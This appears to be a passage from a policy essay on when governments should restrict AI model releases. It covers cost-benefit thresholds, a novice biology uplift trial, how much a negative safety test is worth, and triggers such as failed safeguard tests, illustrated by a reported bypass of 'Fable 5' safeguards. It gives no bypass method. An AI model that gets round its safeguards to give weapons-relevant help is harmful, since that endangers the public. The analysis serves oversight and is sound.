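As an invented example, suppose withholding a model costs $0.5 billion and would avert 30% of a $100 billion harm. A government should then withhold the model if it puts the probability of the harm above 0.5/(0.3 × 100), or about 1.7%.

| Change to one input | Threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.7% |
| Cost rises to $1 billion | 3.3% |
| Share averted falls to 10% | 5% |
| Share averted rises to 60% | 0.8% |
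| Harm falls to $10 billion | 17% |
| Harm rises to $1 trillion | 0.17% |

For a harm of $1 billion, the threshold would be 167%, so withholding would cost too much even if the harm were certain. The share of harm averted depends largely on how soon attackers would find a substitute. If withholding hurt defenders more than attackers, the share would be negative, and no probability of harm would justify withholding.

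The threshold also depends on what officials could do later. If they let a hosted model open to the public and close it at the first signs of abuse, they might avert 20% of the harm. Withholding it from the start would avert 30%, so acting early adds only 10 percentage points, and the threshold rises to about 5%. If the developer publishes the weights, officials can do almost nothing later, so the threshold stays near 1.7%.

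This rule's greatest weakness is that nobody knows p very well. Suppose three experts put it at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The average, 3.7%, favours intervention, but the median, 1%, does not. The experts' disagreement matters more than the arithmetic, and there is no record of similar disasters to show which of them is right.

Errors also add up when officials use the rule repeatedly. Suppose 100 models each have a true probability of 0.5%, low enough that the government should leave them all alone. If officials mistakenly put 25 of them at 2%, four times the true risk, they will withhold those models. Each decision costs $0.5 billion and prevents an expected $0.15 billion of harm, for a total net loss of $8.75 billion.

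An official can also lower the probability needed to justify action by imagining a larger disaster, as in the reasoning about the hydrogen bomb. Each tenfold increase in the size of the disaster, H, cuts that threshold to a tenth, and nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.17% from one of 0.017%.

The calculation is still useful because officials must state their assumptions to do it. They can then check whether the decision changes within the range of plausible inputs. If it does, a milder measure may be easier to justify. For example, a short delay that cost $50 million and averted 10% of the $100 billion harm would have a threshold of 0.5%.

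### A laboratory trial with novices

One way to estimate the danger is to measure how much a model helps people do something difficult. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them all internet access. About half, chosen at random, could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

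The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks used a virus not known to cause disease to model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
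|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main result could easily be chance. The data are compatible with AI dividing the success rate by about four or multiplying it by 2.6. Participants with AI did better in cell culture, though this could also be chance. For 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more participants with AI than without it completed the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

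The models were less helpful than their test scores suggested. They gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows technique better than text. Over the study, participants with AI lost confidence in its usefulness, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

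These results are evidence against the claim that a chatbot in 2025 could enable an ordinary novice to build a virus. About 95% of the participants with AI failed, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials alone, do the work without those simplifications, and then put the separate steps together.

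But the trial doesn't show that current models are safe. By December 2026, the models in it were more than a year old. The trial was also too small for such a difficult task. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

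Even a good estimate of how much AI multiplies the chance of harm would not settle whether to intervene, because the added risk also depends on the chance without AI. If novices have a 0.1% chance of causing the $100 billion harm without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by 2.6, it adds 0.16 percentage points, far below the threshold of 1.7 points. If the chance without AI were 2%, the same multiplier would add 3.2 points, and the government should act. The trial gives an idea of the multiplier but can't provide the starting probability.

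### What a reassuring test is worth

How much officials should trust a reassuring test result depends on how likely the test was to detect the danger. Suppose they begin with a 4% probability that a model would cause the $100 billion harm. If a test with a 90% chance of detecting such a model and a 5% chance of a false alarm finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.4%, and they can allow the release. If the test had only a 36% chance of detecting such a model and the same false alarm rate, the same result would lower the probability to about 2.7%, which is still above the threshold.

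Written tests can overstate how much a model helps a novice. Experts usually write the questions, using technical terms a beginner wouldn't know. An expert can also notice when an answer is wrong, while a beginner may follow bad advice for a week before discovering the mistake.

Trials with people can instead underestimate the risk. In the laboratory trial, participants had four hours of training in using AI and couldn't study outside their sessions, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use the model or connect it to specialised biology software. However, participants who used AI more heavily did not do significantly better at cell culture, so practice alone might not help much.

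Developers may therefore be unable to say confidently whether a model is dangerous. Zhang reports that after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out its next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". A law that required proof of safety would keep such a model from ever being released, while one that required proof of danger would leave officials unable to stop it. Officials have to decide how much uncertainty to accept for each kind of release.

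### Five possible triggers, applied to Fable 5

A rule also has to specify what triggers an intervention. The order on Fable 5 followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards, but officials could have used several other triggers.

| Trigger | What officials would have to show | What it would have implied for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The underlying model can do something dangerous | A review before launch, but no new reason to act on 12 June |
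| Marginal risk | The model adds to what other tools already offer | No order over the flaws demonstrated, unless the bypass could unlock much more |
| Safety case | The developer's argument for release is inadequate or has failed | An order only if that argument depended on preventing every bypass |
| Failed safeguard test | Somebody can get past the safeguards | A shutdown under a strict standard, or a repair under one that considers severity |
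| Recorded attempts at misuse | People have tried to cause harm with the model | Probably an order if any attempt is enough, but none on the public record if an attempt has to succeed |

A capability threshold works well as a reason to start a review. Zhang describes AI companies' safety policies as if-then commitments, in which a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger protection. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so it would presumably have crossed any hacking threshold that Mythos 5 did. But Anthropic had already added safeguards for this reason, and the model did not become more capable between the launch and the order. A threshold based only on capability would have treated the two models alike, although the public could use one much less freely than the other.

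A marginal-risk trigger would have favoured Anthropic on the evidence the company described, unless officials could show that the bypass gave access to abilities closer to those of Mythos 5. But officials and the developer can disagree about which models to compare.

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a particular release is safe enough. It puts the burden of proof on the company that knows the model best. In a sensible safety case for Fable 5, the developer would have allowed for narrow bypasses and explained how it would find and repair them. The Amazon finding would then have tested the repair plan without automatically invalidating the case. The weakness is that the developer chooses the argument, so outside reviewers should agree beforehand which findings would refute it.

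A failed safeguard test is the closest match to the evidence the government apparently used. It is a good trigger for hosted models because the company can repair the fault, as Anthropic did. But as Anthropic argued, nearly every model would fail if any bypass counted, so officials should also ask how much help the bypass gives, how often it works, and how much skill it requires.

Recorded attempts are the most direct evidence that people want to misuse a model, but Anthropic and its rivals already see many attempts on their closed models, so acting on attempts alone would mean constant shutdowns. Requiring a successful attack would avoid this, but the government would then be acting after misuse. Recorded attempts are an even less suitable trigger for open-weight models, and relying on them could reward a company for not looking closely at its own logs.

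The most sensible arrangement would use a capability threshold to decide which models need a review, and a safety case backed by severe tests of their safeguards to decide how widely to release them. Before ordering a shutdown, officials should also check how much benefit it would add, because a failed test doesn't always justify one. For Fable 5, this would probably have meant a rapid repair with close monitoring, unless secret evidence showed that the bypass was much more serious than Anthropic said.

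### Written findings and orders that expire

The Atlantic Council proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model that people already use. The criteria would cover which capabilities matter, how much notice a company gets, how it can appeal, and what distinguishes a repairable fault from an emergency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would review models, and the export-control office could act only on the center's written finding. Different agencies would therefore judge the danger and enforce the order, but the center lacks money and a confirmed director.

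Before suspending public access in an emergency, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees in both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence.

Read literally, the required finding of "ongoing harm" would prevent the government from acting before misuse. A better standard would also allow a finding that serious harm is likely and that waiting would make it much harder to prevent. The expiry rule has a similar problem. If a dangerous fault remained unrepaired after 30 days, the original evidence would still be valid, but the government might have no new evidence to offer. It should be able to renew the order by showing that the danger persists.

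### Public thresholds and a deadline for review

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but wants developers to be able to predict whether the rules cover them. She points out that export controls on encryption long used public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could similarly publish the hacking abilities that trigger a review without publishing the test questions.

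Like the European Commission, she considers training compute a rough guide to danger, so she would use it only as a first screen. The objection to public thresholds is that companies will design around them. A developer can stay just under the compute limit, and additional training that uses little compute can make a model more dangerous without putting it over the limit. Testing what the model can do would catch some of these cases, and officials could update the criteria as they learned more.

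De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model by default. The government would have to name its legal authority and explain why if it wanted to restrict the model for longer. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal. Every year the public would learn how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took, and how they ended.

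A deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers, but an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through. This risk matters most for open weights. Officials could reduce it by pausing the deadline while a developer withholds information, and by allowing only hosted access by default if they haven't finished testing the weights in time.

### Licensing

Licensing, which Mark and Scher call approval regulation, would reverse De Mooy's default, because a developer would have to wait for officials to approve the model. They describe three American examples. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design and then separately approve its production. Drug regulators supervise a medicine through several stages of testing and continue to monitor it after approval. Nuclear regulators require permission both to build a reactor and to operate it.

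The multi-stage approach suits AI better than a single decision on launch day, because officials can learn about a model while the developer can still change it. But Mark and Scher would have developers make a safety case before development starts, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. An honest case at that point could cover only the developer's security, its planned tests and the results that would make it stop, and the developer would have to make the case for release later.

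Licensing would require a new law in the United States, and it might be too slow to keep up with AI. A licence for a fixed aircraft design can remain useful for years, whereas a developer may retrain its model within months. A full review after every change would be impractical, so regulators would have to decide which changes could make the model materially more dangerous.

### Time-limited review and staggered release

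The Economist's leader in Mint supports an evaluation period, followed by release to trusted institutions and then to everyone else. It argues that a permanent block is unworkable because Chinese open models are only months behind the best American ones. Withholding several generations of models could also give great power to the few people with access, then cause chaos when everyone else suddenly got them. Gradual releases would give society time to adapt to smaller changes.

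The leader argues that elected politicians should decide how much risk to accept, then leave the technical assessment to specialists. It suggests industry bodies under government supervision, like those in finance and electric power. These bodies could draw on more expertise than the government has, but their members would be judging their own and their competitors' products. Independent testers should therefore have a deciding role, and officials should be able to overrule the industry bodies.

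A time limit on restrictions is a reasonable default for models that find software flaws, but harder to justify in biology, where defences take much longer to prepare. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the government should be able to extend the restriction for as long as it can show, at regular reviews, that the model still adds serious danger.
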